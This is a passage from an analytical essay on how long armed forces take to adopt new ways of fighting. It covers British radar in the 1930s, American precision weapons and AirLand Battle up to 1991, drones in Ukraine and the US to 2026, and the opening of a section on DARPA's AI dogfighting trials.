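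The Biggin Hill trials provide a more cautious estimate. If the RAF had waited for the radar station expected in July 1937, the trials would have started 11 months later. If every later step had slipped by as much, the RAF would have held its successful exercise of August 1939 in July 1940, when the Battle of Britain was already under way. Some steps, such as building the stations, would probably have gone ahead on time anyway.

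The innovation lag to 1940 was five and a half years, but only two to three if counted from mature equipment. Radar performed well in tests in April 1937, and the first five stations began continuous operation in September 1938. Germany chose the date of the battle, so the system might have worked somewhat earlier. But Dowding was short of squadrons in September 1939, which suggests that the system could not have sustained a long campaign much sooner.

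| Stage | Began | Ended | Overlapped with | Held up the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 1934 | 1937 | All other stages | No |
| Validation | 1936 | 1939 | All other stages | No |
| Adoption | 1936 | 1940 | All other stages | No |
| Fielding | 1936 | 1940 | All other stages | Yes |

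## American precision weapons, 1972–1991

Laser-guided bombs changed much less between 1972 and 1991 than the American forces that used them. American aircraft dropped about 9,000 of the bombs on Southeast Asia during the Linebacker air operations of 1972 and roughly as many in the Gulf War of 1991, as Krepinevich pointed out in The National Interest. The 1972 campaign helped to halt a North Vietnamese invasion of the South but did not win the war. In 1991 the United States and its allies drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in six weeks.

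Watts (2007), in *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks*, counts 9,243 laser-guided bombs dropped in 1991: 8,345 by the Air Force, 632 by the Navy and 266 by the Marine Corps. Krepinevich gives no source for his 1972 figure, but it is plausible. Watts estimates that laser-guided bombs made up at most a third of one per cent of the 8 million tons that American aircraft dropped in the whole Vietnam War, which allows for up to 27,000 of them at about a ton each. Although the 1972 and 1991 totals are similar, the pace was faster in 1991. Over the main campaign from May to October 1972, 9,000 bombs come to about 50 a day, compared with about 215 a day over the 43 days of the Gulf War.

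### A bomb that worked in 1968

A crew aims a laser-guided bomb by shining a laser on the target, and the bomb uses a sensor in its nose to steer towards the reflected light. Two companies built competing versions in the mid-1960s. Texas Instruments had worse first results than its rival but won, because its cheaper design allowed eight test drops instead of four and became more accurate during them.

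In a combat trial between May and August 1968, more than half of 76 laser-guided bombs hit their targets directly. When pilots dive-bombed heavily defended targets with ordinary bombs, half of them landed more than 500 feet away. In 1969 about 85 per cent of the large laser-guided bombs worked properly, and those landed 9.6 feet from the target on average.

The attacks on the Thanh Hoa bridge, south of Hanoi, show how much this accuracy mattered. Between 1965 and 1968 American forces flew about 870 sorties against the bridge and lost 11 aircraft without bringing down a span. On 13 May 1972, 14 fighters dropped 24 laser-guided bombs and 48 unguided ones and knocked one end of the bridge off its support.

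Laser-guided bombs depended on a scarce device that aimed the laser at the target. At first a second aircraft had to carry it and circle the target in a steady turn, which was far too dangerous near Hanoi. In April 1972 the Air Force received six pods that let a crew manoeuvre while keeping the laser on the target, but it lost two of the pods in July. In 1991 the American air commander had more than a hundred aircraft that could find targets and attack them with laser-guided bombs.

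By 1972 the bomb was therefore mature for use in daylight and clear air. Better equipment for attacking at night reached some units only in the early 1980s.

### Looking beyond the front line

The October 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours showed American officers what modern Soviet weapons could do. Egyptian infantry destroyed Israeli tanks with guided missiles, and anti-aircraft missiles made it dangerous for Israeli aircraft to support the ground forces. In less than three weeks the two sides lost more tanks than the US Army had in Europe. American planners concluded that the first battle of a new war might decide the outcome, leaving no time to learn by fighting.

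American planners expected the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact to attack Europe in successive waves. An army that beat the first wave might have little left to stop the second, so they planned to attack the later waves while those forces were still on the roads behind the front. NATO's version of the plan aimed to delay, disrupt and destroy the rear forces, according to War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy*.

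Soviet officers did some of the most ambitious thinking about the new weapons. Krepinevich (2002), in *The Military-Technical Revolution*, a Pentagon assessment he wrote in 1992, dates their extensive writing on the subject from the late 1970s. They described a "reconnaissance-strike complex", a network of sensors, command posts and long-range weapons that could hit targets across an entire country. Andrew Marshall, whose office commissioned the assessment, recalled that the Americans were developing the underlying technology while the Soviets worked out its consequences. Because such weapons worried the Soviets so much, his office suggested investing more in them. A force can therefore rely on a rival for part of its search if it reads the rival's journals.

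### The Army's two manuals

The US Army's first response to the 1973 war was the 1976 edition of its main field manual, *Operations*. General William DePuy, who led the Army's new Training and Doctrine Command, wanted a force that could win the first battle while outnumbered. Under his manual, commanders were to defend well forward, keep few reserves and shift units sideways to meet the main attack.

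Critics inside and outside the Army objected that this method was too passive and had no good answer to the second wave. General Donn Starry had helped to write the manual, but he came to share that concern when he commanded a corps in Germany. He took over DePuy's command in 1977. *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Cook and colleagues, 2003) recounts that briefings on small, accurate nuclear weapons impressed him. But he doubted that using nuclear weapons early was wise, and concluded that the same accuracy would let conventional weapons stop the tanks.

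Starry's command published an outline of the new concept in 1981, and the Army made it official in the 1982 edition of *Operations*. Under AirLand Battle, as the doctrine was called, a force would attack the later waves while fighting the first. It would also try to seize the initiative, which required junior commanders to act without waiting for orders.

The Army replaced the first manual in only six years. Publishing a flawed answer early probably helped, because it gave officers a definite text to criticise. The British army of the 1930s had also written doctrine before it had the evidence, but it kept that doctrine when the trials went badly. The Army's replacement doctrine, AirLand Battle, required corps commanders to find and hit forces far behind the front, but in 1982 they had few conventional weapons or sensors for doing so.

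### Assault Breaker

The main attempt to prove that such weapons could work was Assault Breaker, a programme run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research. Van Atta and colleagues trace the idea to 1975, when Leland Strom, a radar expert at the agency, proposed guiding a missile towards a group of tanks with a radar that detected moving vehicles. The agency's director approved the programme in May 1978.

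An aircraft flying well behind its own lines would find an enemy column by radar. A ground centre would combine the radar picture with other intelligence and order a missile launch. The radar would then correct the missile's course. Over the target, the missile would release small munitions that searched for tanks on their own.

The director worried that this chain was fragile. If each of n steps works with probability p, and a failure at any step ruins the attack, the whole chain works with probability:

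p^n

An attack with four steps succeeds 66 per cent of the time if each step works 90 per cent of the time, and 41 per cent if each works 80 per cent of the time.

DARPA tested the parts of Assault Breaker separately before combining them. In the last test, late in 1982, five munitions each hit a different tank. But several earlier shots had failed, and a second type of munition hit nothing in the final tests. Those tests also used a ground radar in place of the airborne one, and the tanks were stationary, though dealing with moving targets was a large part of the problem. The RAF had also done without the real radar at Biggin Hill, but its bombers moved and changed course. Assault Breaker's results could convince a fair sceptic that the parts worked, but not yet that the system would stop an army.

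No service adopted the whole system. The Army would have had to depend on Air Force radar, and the Air Force would have had to find targets for the Army. Both also feared losing money they wanted for new tanks and fighters. In 1984 they agreed to share a single radar aircraft, JSTARS, and to build separate missiles. The Army's missile made its first successful flight in April 1988, and the radar had its first full flight test that December.

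Two unfinished JSTARS aircraft flew 49 sorties in the Gulf War. During the fighting at Khafji, a Saudi border town, they detected 80 Iraqi vehicles heading for the battle, and air attacks stopped the column. The Army fired 32 of its new missiles, but with warheads for soft targets such as missile sites and supply dumps. It cancelled the tank-hunting version in 2003. DARPA's *Assault Breaker* credits the programme with laying the technological foundation for several successful weapons. That credit is fair for the programme's individual parts, but Van Atta and colleagues are also right that the services never made the transition its planners intended.

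### What the training ranges measured

The Air Force began its Red Flag exercises at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada in 1975. Studies of the Vietnam War had suggested that a pilot was most likely to be shot down in his first ten combat missions, so the Air Force meant the exercises to provide those ten missions in peacetime. Squadrons that had trained in Soviet tactics played the enemy. Instruments on each aircraft sent its position, speed and simulated shots to the ground, and instructors replayed the fight for the crews.

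The Army opened its National Training Center at Fort Irwin, in the California desert, in the early 1980s. Weapons there fired harmless laser pulses along with blanks, and sensors on soldiers and vehicles registered the hits. A resident force using Soviet methods usually beat the visiting battalions, whose officers then reviewed the recorded battle with instructors.

Both ranges recorded positions and hits, which replaced opinions about who had won. But Fort Irwin tested battalions, while AirLand Battle doctrine assigned deep attack mainly to corps, which are many times larger. The records were therefore good evidence about crews and small units but weak evidence about deep attack, the most novel part of the doctrine.

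Peacetime bombing scores could also mislead. The F-16 fighter had a computer that showed the pilot where an unguided bomb would land. F-16s did so well in the Air Force's bombing competitions that many officers thought ordinary bombs would be nearly as effective as guided ones, and cheaper. Those scores depended on releasing the bombs from low altitude. For a small aiming error e, measured in radians, a release height h and a dive angle θ, a bomb misses by roughly:

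e × h / sin θ

Watts assumes an error of 0.005 radians and a dive of 45 degrees. A bomb released from 3,500 feet then misses by about 25 feet, which is close enough to damage many targets. The competitions accurately measured bombing from low altitudes like this, but in 1991 crews often released from 18,000 feet to stay above the anti-aircraft guns. From there, the same error makes the bomb miss by about 127 feet.

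### Why the Air Force held back

After Vietnam the Air Force kept improving laser-guided bombs but did not build its plans around them. General John Vogt, who had relied on them as air commander in 1972, later led the American air forces in Europe. In 1975 he argued that darkness or very bad weather would make the bombs unusable there for nine months of the year.

On the second day of the 1991 air campaign, 22 of the 42 laser-guided bombs released by F-117 stealth aircraft missed because of the weather. The Air Force had done little to overcome this limitation. It discovered only in the late 1980s that Europe's humid air weakened lasers more than the air over Vietnam had. Around the same time, it successfully tested cheap guidance kits that did not need clear air, then ignored them until after the Gulf War.

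Watts also blames the culture of fighter squadrons, in which a pilot's standing had long depended on his skill at dive-bombing. A bomb that corrected its own course made that skill less valuable. This explanation is hard to test, but it fits Air Force leaders' preference for buying aircraft rather than munitions.

Neither Air Force nor Navy attack squadrons expected guided bombs to be the main weapon in 1991. A small group of planners, notably Lieutenant Colonel David Deptula and Colonel John Warden, built the air campaign around them anyway. The Air Force committed firmly to guided weapons after seeing the results, and the Navy took another decade to do so.

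### Equipment, volunteers and training

The Army began developing the M1 tank and the Apache attack helicopter in the early 1970s, several years before AirLand Battle. Units started receiving the M1 in the early 1980s and the Apache in the mid-1980s. If the Army had published its 1982 AirLand Battle manual in 1976, its units would still have been waiting for much of the equipment.

The Army also had to rebuild its ranks after the draft ended in 1973. In 1980 only about half of its recruits had finished high school, compared with more than nine in ten by the late 1980s. Volunteers served longer than conscripts, which made it worthwhile to teach them more demanding methods.

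Even so, a large force cannot train once and be finished, because people keep leaving. Suppose that each battalion visits a training range every c years and that a share q of its soldiers remains from one year to the next. Averaged over all battalions, the share of soldiers who have trained there with their present unit is:

(1 − q^c) / (−c × ln q)

In a hypothetical army of 100 battalions with training places for 25 a year, each battalion trains every four years. If a third of the soldiers leave each year, about 49 per cent of the army has had the training at any given time. Doubling the number of places raises the share to 69 per cent, while a better manual would not change the share in either case.

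Small fleets can be fielded faster. The plan for the F-117 was to deliver the first operational aircraft in four years by skipping the usual prototype stage. William Perry, then the Pentagon's head of research, gave the programme his personal attention, and the Air Force needed only enough aircraft for one wing.

Major weapons still take more than a decade to field on average. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, measures the time from a programme's start until the first units can operate the weapon. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the 43 current major programmes that had reached this point took an average of 11 years (132 months). Another 17 are expected to take about 12.4 years (149 months). This estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out six programmes that don't yet have a new date. GAO's *Weapon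 Systems Acquisition*, published on 3 December 2026, puts the average at 12 years.

Much of this time passes before the innovation lag begins, while engineers are still making the technology work. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes on the Pentagon's fast track started with immature technology. The F-15EX fighter started with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. Moving faster also carries risks, which Scanlon (2026) links to cuts to testing staff in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

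### Two readings of 1991

On one view, the Gulf War completed the change, because American forces finally had equipment, doctrine and training that worked together. They struck Iraq's air defences, command posts and army at the same time, and their ground attack lasted 100 hours.

Krepinevich considered the 1991 Gulf War an early stage. He saw no dramatic change in doctrine or organisation, and compared the war to the British tank attack at Cambrai in 1917, which hinted at what tanks might do later. The United States needed nearly six months to connect its systems, and even then used only a fraction of their potential. Commanders also struggled to find out what their bombs had destroyed.

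His comparison of bomb totals is the weakest part of the case because it doesn't account for the faster pace and wider range of targets in 1991. He also gives too little credit to AirLand Battle, which had changed the Army's doctrine nine years earlier. His evidence about poorly connected systems is much stronger. Gray (2006), in *Recognizing and Understanding Revolutionary Change in Warfare*, cautions that only war can test such a change, and even war may not do so reliably. Iraq gave its opponents months to prepare and then fought them in open desert.

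The length of the lag depends on which reading is right. Watts's figures suggest a date between the two, because by the 2001 Afghan campaign use of unguided bombs had fallen sharply and the Navy had also accepted guided ones. In 1992, Krepinevich thought the change might take another one or two decades.

| When the change was complete | Lag from 1972 |
|---|---|
| In the Gulf War, 1991 | 19 years |
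| When guided bombs became the normal choice, about 2001 | 29 years |
| At the end of Krepinevich's forecast, 2002–2012 | 30 to 40 years |

The start date may also have to be later. Krepinevich had in mind a network of sensors and weapons whose technology was not mature in 1972. JSTARS was still under development in 1991, so the innovation lag for the network had hardly begun by then.

If 1991 is the end point, search took about eight years, validation 16, the Army's adoption ten and fielding 11. These add up to 45 years, but the stages overlapped so much that only 18 years passed between the 1973 war and 1991. Validation was the longest stage, but it caused little delay because units were receiving equipment and training while it continued. Fielding limited the pace for the force as a whole, but adoption did so for the laser-guided bomb, since the Air Force could have ordered many more targeting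 pods in the 1970s if it had wanted them.

| Stage | Began | Ended | Overlapped with | Held up the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 1973 | 1981 | All other stages | No |
| Validation | 1975 | 1991 | All other stages | No |
| Adoption | 1976 | About 1986 (Army); after 1991 (guided bombs) | All other stages | Yes, for guided bombs |
| Fielding | 1980 | 1991 | All other stages | Yes, for the force as a whole |

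## Small drones in Ukraine and in the US armed forces, 2006–2026

Since 2022 Ukraine and the United States have had access to much the same cheap drone technology, but Ukraine has made far more use of it. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). By late August the Pentagon's main programme for small attack drones had received 13,440, about half a day's output at the rate Zelensky gave.

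Ukraine was fighting for its survival and the United States was not, so comparing them tests how much danger shortens the innovation lag. But their access to the technology was not quite equal. American law restricts Chinese parts in weapons, while Ukrainian manufacturers rely on them. Steckler (2026) points out in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that a Ukrainian drone worker also earns about a tenth of an American factory wage.

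### Experiments in Ukrainian units

When Russia began its full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukrainian units used commercial drones to find targets and make limited strikes because they were outnumbered and needed a quick substitute for soldiers and guns. Colonel Mykyta Zhuiko describes in Small Wars Journal how small units and volunteer networks tested tactics on their own. The units that did well attracted money and official support, and one of them, led by Robert Brovdi, became the model for the country's drone forces.

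The best-known product of these experiments is the first-person-view (FPV) attack drone. It carries an explosive charge, and the pilot flies it into the target using live video from its camera. Most of the expendable drones used in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

Units learned the result of each change almost at once, because a pilot could usually see whether the drone had reached its target. But one analyst estimates that at least 80 per cent of a mission's success depends on the pilot's skill, so a unit that hits more targets may have better pilots rather than better drones. The evidence for a change became convincing when many units got similar results.

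Senior Ukrainian leaders at first resisted FPV drones because they seemed low-tech. They later had the same doubts about fibre-optic drones, which trail a thin cable that carries the picture and the pilot's commands, so jamming cannot cut the link. Steckler, who takes this account from the defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska, adds that Russia gained an early advantage before the Ukrainian leaders gave way. Even a threat to national survival did not prevent this resistance, though it made the harm visible within months, in the form of lost ground. The volunteers' money probably mattered too, because it let units keep experimenting while their superiors were unconvinced.

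In February 2024 Ukraine made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch of the armed forces. Zhuiko concludes that a major innovation took about two years of large-scale war. That was very quick, but the innovation lag was longer than two years. Camera drones had been on sale for years before 2022, and Ukraine had been at war since 2014. Adoption ended in 2024 at the earliest, because a new branch provides posts and a budget, but officers' careers and official doctrine may take longer to change.

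Zhuiko also points to Delta, a Ukrainian system that combines satellite images, drone video and battlefield reports into a single picture and often lets units strike within minutes of finding a target. Delta raises the operating tempo but does not shorten the innovation lag.

### Approval in two weeks

Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years on average to test and approve an unmanned system. It has since cut this to as little as two weeks. Russian jamming keeps forcing design changes, so the time saved adds up over successive versions. If a force needs five versions of a drone, approving them one after another takes seven and a half years at 18 months each, but only ten weeks at two weeks each. Two weeks is the best case, so the usual saving must be smaller.

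Faster approval also lets more bad equipment through. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that this did not worry his unit: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." Units can afford to do this because the drones are cheap. A unit that throws away 100 drones at $1,000 each has lost $100,000, roughly the price of one American Switchblade, a small guided weapon that circles until its operator picks a target.

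### Ten million drones and 50,000 pilots

Many people were sceptical when Zelensky first promised a million drones a year. He now wants 20 million, with foreign help. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) puts the current output of long-range drones at about 300 a day.

On 11 October 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry announced that its procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. Powers (2026) reports these figures correctly in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, but the headline is wrong because the figure covers deliveries to one agency, not national production, and the increase was almost 270 per cent. Deliveries grew more slowly than orders, which suggests that factories were struggling to keep up, although some delay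 is normal when orders rise so fast.

Ukraine also trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, at over 30 centres. Soldiers say an FPV pilot needs roughly three months to become even minimally effective. If pilots start at a steady rate, about 12,500 of them are still learning at any time:

50,000 a year × 0.25 years = 12,500

Software has made some of the pilot's work easier. According to a 2025 estimate that Steckler cites, AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so a unit needs to send one or two drones for each one that arrives, instead of five to ten. Strikes are still not very precise, and every drone, or at best every group of drones, needs a pilot.

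By 2024 Ukrainian drones were affecting whole campaigns. Sea drones had helped drive much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from Crimea, and a NATO official estimated that air attacks had disrupted up to 15 per cent of Russia's oil-refining capacity. Since then, fielding has been the stage that limits Ukraine most. It has plenty of ideas and approves them quickly, but it still needs more drones and more people to fly them.

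### From Task Force ODIN to the Apache and the Shadow

The US Army had promising results with drones 16 years before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In Iraq in 2006, an aviation brigade paired the drones of a unit called Task Force ODIN with Apache attack helicopters. Colonel A. T. Ball, who commanded the brigade, said the pairing raised the success rate of missions from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. The result justified a proper trial, which was still needed because Ball was judging his own brigade.

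Task Force ODIN kept upgrading its equipment and assigned each aircraft to whatever the mission needed. Its drones watched an area continuously and relayed radio messages over long distances, neither of which helicopters could do. The Army did not build on this way of working after the deployment. Adoption was the limiting stage, because the equipment, the method and some encouraging evidence already existed.

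In 2014 the Army began pairing Apaches with the RQ-7 Shadow, a reconnaissance drone, mainly to replace an old scout helicopter it was retiring. The Army knew the Shadow well, and the manufacturer had designed it to work with the Apache. But the Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in some of the wind and rain that Apaches could handle. Its controls also added work for crews who were already busy. Infantry brigades had valued the same drone for reconnaissance, according to a former operator, while aviation units considered it a liability.

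Some units stopped taking their Shadows on combat deployments, but the Army kept the programme going until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. In 2024, months after announcing that it would end the programme, the Army was still publishing papers praising the idea.

Steckler blames a culture that promotes officers who persist and report success. He took part in the programme and may be harsher than an outsider, but his best evidence does not depend on his opinion: units left the equipment at home when they went to war, which they rarely do with equipment they find useful. Validation was the limiting stage, because the people who knew that the pairing did not work had no good way to tell those who could end it. With an honest assessment of the Shadow, the Army would have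 gone back to looking for a better idea several years earlier.

Army aviators also had little desire to look. In 2016 Major General Michael Lundy, who ran the Army's aviation centre, said the service already had thousands of drones and that buying too many more would take away from crewed aircraft.

### The MQ-8C: one year to fly, six to clear

In 2012, after an urgent request from commanders the previous year, the US Navy awarded a $262 million contract for the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter far larger than an FPV drone. The aircraft flew a year later, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019. The Navy grounded the fleet for months after accidents in 2020 and decided in 2024 to retire the aircraft.

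Six of the seven years between contract and clearance came after the first flight. If the engineers had built the aircraft twice as fast, the Navy would have saved only about six months. Validation was the limiting stage, although engineers were also still developing the aircraft during those six years. The accidents suggest that the testers had good reason to be careful.

### Replicator and LUCAS

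In 2023 the Pentagon launched the Replicator Initiative to deliver several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds of drones, most of them Switchblades.

Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a major cause. The initiative had no budget of its own because the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, wanted to avoid creating new bureaucracy. It had to use the services' money, so the services insisted on their usual contracts, and a committee of their representatives chose the aircraft. Two offices then managed the Switchblade, one for the aircraft and one for its munition. Units received the drones without new doctrine for using them.

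American industry was short of capacity, but the services themselves chose to buy a $100,000 weapon for Replicator, a programme meant to deliver large numbers. Officials have an interest in blaming procedures rather than their own choices. Adoption was the limiting stage, because Replicator had the support of senior leaders but lacked the money, posts and doctrine that would have committed the services to it.

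The Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS) reached combat much faster. SpektreWorks, a firm that may have had as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying in combat in the war with Iran less than a year later. The first squadron was announced on 3 December 2025, according to Seapower's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). The squadron's drones can also take off from a ship.

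SpektreWorks had copied the Shahed, an Iranian drone already used heavily in Ukraine and the Middle East. Iran and Russia had therefore done the search and much of the validation, and the United States only had to build the copy, check that it worked and train people to launch it.

Fielding was the stage that held LUCAS back, because the United States has so far produced such drones in small numbers. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had sent more than 25,000 uncrewed and counter-drone systems to its forces in the Middle East that year. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) shows that more than 24,000 of these were for defence against drones and just over 1,300 were one-way attack drones. Ukraine makes about 1,300 long-range drones every four or five days.

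### Drone Dominance

The Drone Dominance Program, the Pentagon's largest effort to buy small attack drones, has $1.1 billion to spend over two years. Companies compete in four trials called Gauntlets, about six months apart, and the best win orders. The War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026) sets a goal of more than 200,000 drones by 2027, with the price of each falling from $5,000 to about $3,000. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) gives the results of the second trial.

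| | Gauntlet 1 | Gauntlet 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time and place | February–March 2026, Fort Benning | Late summer 2026, Fort Carson |
| Range | 24 per cent of drones reached 10 km | All 11 types tested at long distance reached 15 km |
| Planned purchase | About 30,000 | About 60,000 |

The range figures probably overstate the progress, because the Gauntlet 2 figure covers only the drone types that flew the long-distance test, while the earlier figure seems to cover every drone. Even so, the best designs clearly improved within half a year.

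A Ukrainian design, entered with a British partner, won Gauntlet 1 with 99.3 points out of 100. The American firm Neros came second with 87.5. The operators had trained for only two hours, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*. A trial with so little training favors drones that are easy to fly, which is sensible for a force with few experienced pilots. But it cannot show how the same drones would perform with pilots who had trained for three months, as in Ukraine.

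Delivery has been much slower than testing. In June 2026 an official said the programme had ordered 30,000 drones, but Breaking Defense (2026) noted that the programme's public tracker listed only 20,000. The contracts required companies to deliver half the drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. By 25 August, more than five months after the trial, they had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 then on order, and only three of the 11 companies had finished. Some of the delivered drones were still awaiting inspection.

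Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, attributes the delay mainly to a shortage of motors, batteries, sensors and chips from outside China. Fielding is therefore the limiting stage. At the average pace of those five months, the 60,000 drones planned after Gauntlet 2 would take almost two years to arrive. Deliveries should speed up, since the programme placed large orders to encourage companies to build parts factories.

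The numbers also look small compared with how many drones a war uses. In October 2025 Ukraine was deploying about 9,000 a day. At that rate, a stock of 200,000 would last 22 days, and the enemy would have begun to adapt to those drones by then. Factories that can keep producing new designs would therefore be more useful than a large stock of this year's drones.

### Has Ukraine disproved Rosen?

Zhuiko agrees with Rosen that innovation took decades of peacetime work in the forces Rosen studied. He argues that the central laboratories, long test cycles and rigid bureaucracies of the industrial age made it slow, and that commercial technology, instant communication and experiments by small units have removed those limits. He thinks senior leaders still matter, but mainly because they combine and spread what the units have learned.

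The American record counts against this argument. If digital technology had removed Rosen's limits everywhere, US forces should have fielded drones much faster, since they could buy the same commercial technology, had far more money and could study the war in Ukraine from its first day. Yet Replicator delivered only hundreds of drones in two years.

Ukraine may instead have been quick because it faced an existential threat, used cheap equipment and could tolerate failure. Zhuiko includes the threat among the causes, but it cannot explain everything, because Ukraine was much slower with expensive aircraft. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send it F-16 fighters, and top Ukrainian pilots soon began training. The first jets arrived in August 2024, but pilots needed several more months to fly them consistently and had crashes linked to their own errors. Foreign suppliers caused part of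 the delay, but not the months of learning after the jets arrived. France also faced a threat to its survival in the winter of 1939–40, but still could not turn its tank crews into working armoured divisions in eight months.

The LUCAS drone entered combat during the US war with Iran, which did not threaten the survival of the United States. Its use suggests how much a low price and a proven design can achieve without such a threat. Low prices probably explain much of the tolerance of failure, since a force can afford to discard a bad drone but not a bad fighter jet.

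Earlier American wars also show that fighting alone does not guarantee quick learning. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the Army and Marine Corps took several years to begin serious work on new counterinsurgency doctrine. Mine-resistant vehicles arrived years after units urgently requested them, and hundreds of soldiers and marines died in the meantime. Task Force ODIN learned quickly in the same period, but the Army did not spread what the task force had learned.

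War can also lead armed forces to field weapons too early. The United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete, and lost more of them to engine trouble than to the enemy. It also rushed the M-16 rifle to marines in Vietnam, where it often failed.

Steckler expects a major war to remove political and bureaucratic obstacles first and cultural resistance somewhat later. But he doubts that it would quickly produce missing parts or make American labour cheaper. Ukraine's experience supports his doubt about parts, since the country has spent years trying to replace Chinese components and has not finished.

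The evidence supports a narrower claim than Zhuiko's. Officers do not have to wait for promotion when a weapon is cheap enough for them to get, test and replace without much help from above. Rosen's limit probably still applies to expensive equipment. It may also determine whether Ukraine's change lasts, because the new branch has not yet had to compete for money and senior posts in peacetime.

### What a peacetime force could copy

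A peacetime force could easily match its testing to the price and risk of the equipment. Trials by the soldiers who will fly it may be enough for a cheap drone with a simple task. A large autonomous aircraft needs far more scrutiny, because a failure could kill people or waste years of work. In May 2025, however, the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74 per cent to the staff of its operational testing office and 80 per cent to its budget. Cuts that large may get cheap drones to troops slightly sooner, but they also weaken the testing of the systems that need it most.

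A peacetime force could also use evidence from other countries' wars. Some American drone firms failed in Ukraine at first, then succeeded after testing and improving their products at the front. The Ukrainian victory in Gauntlet 1 shows the value of that experience. Using this evidence is the closest a peacetime force can come to continuous validation in combat, but the evidence will be weaker for a war in a different region or against a different enemy.

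Giving units money to buy their own equipment would copy another part of the Ukrainian method. Newsroom America's *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes an American plan to do this and to judge success by how fast solutions to problems reach the field. Speed alone is a risky measure, since the Army fielded the Apache–Shadow pairing for a decade without making it useful. A better measure would include whether units choose to keep using what they receive. Steckler recommends anonymous reports on equipment that fails, which would cost little and could be collected in peacetime.

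Careers are harder to change. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, along with new job specialties and career paths for people who work with drones. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives the command's target date as 1 October 2027, and Congress still has to pass the necessary law. Two days later, the Army announced its own autonomy command (Demarest, 2026, *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*).

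If Rosen is right, the career paths will matter more than the commands. The Army still has much to change in those career paths, since its drone operators are enlisted soldiers who are paid less than helicopter pilots.

Armed forces can train drone pilots in peacetime if they have enough time and space. The US Army's new course for small drones lasts three weeks and the Marine Corps offers courses of two to 15 days, but Ukrainian soldiers consider three months necessary. Most American training areas also lack ranges where units can routinely fly and crash drones. The 25th Infantry Division already has a team of 13 that builds and tests its own drones. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon taps USNDA to head its 'Top Drone' competitions* that the Pentagon is organising drone competitions to spread tactics and find talented pilots.

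Exercises cannot fully reproduce an enemy who changes his jamming every few weeks, or the willingness to send soldiers out with barely tested equipment to avoid defeat. A peacetime force also cannot copy Ukraine's low wages. The United States has chosen to do without Chinese parts, and although it can develop other suppliers before a war, that will take years.

The US dates cover small attack drones as a whole, starting with Task Force ODIN. By 2023 the Pentagon had stated, through Replicator, the idea of using cheap drones in large numbers, which Ukraine was already testing in combat. The Army had spent much of the previous decade on a different idea, so the search for the right idea accounts for some of the delay.

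| Country and stage | Began | Ended | Overlapped with | Held up the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine: search | 2022 or earlier | By 2024, with new rounds since | All other stages | No |
| Ukraine: validation | 2022 | By 2024, with new rounds since | All other stages | No |
| Ukraine: adoption | 2022 | 2024 at the earliest | All other stages | Partly, while leaders resisted |
| Ukraine: fielding | 2022 | 2024, but still expanding | All other stages | Yes |
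| United States: search | 2006 | 2023 | Validation, adoption | Partly, before 2022 |
| United States: validation | 2006 | About 2024, mostly by Ukraine | Search, adoption | Partly, before 2022 |
| United States: adoption | 2023 | Unfinished in 2026 | All other stages | Yes, until 2025 |
| United States: fielding | 2025 | Unfinished in 2026 | Adoption | Yes, in 2026 |

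## AI-flown combat aircraft, 2019–2026

In every case so far, people worked out the new way of fighting. In 2019 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began trials in which software searched for one instead. The software practised dogfights (close-range combat between aircraft) in a simulator for less than a year, and in August 2020 it beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. More than six years later, the US Air Force has ordered two types of uncrewed fighter into production and is still testing both.

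### How the software learned to dogfight

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme aims to build pilots' trust in software that flies combat aircraft. It started with dogfights because pilots must master basic manoeuvres before flying harder missions. Its first step, the AlphaDogfight Trials, took place entirely in a simulator. DARPA chose eight teams, ranging from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin to a firm of four people. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) gives the organisers' account of the competition. The competition opened on 30 September 2019, held two early trials against the organisers' own programs, and ended with a three-day final on 18–20 August 2020.

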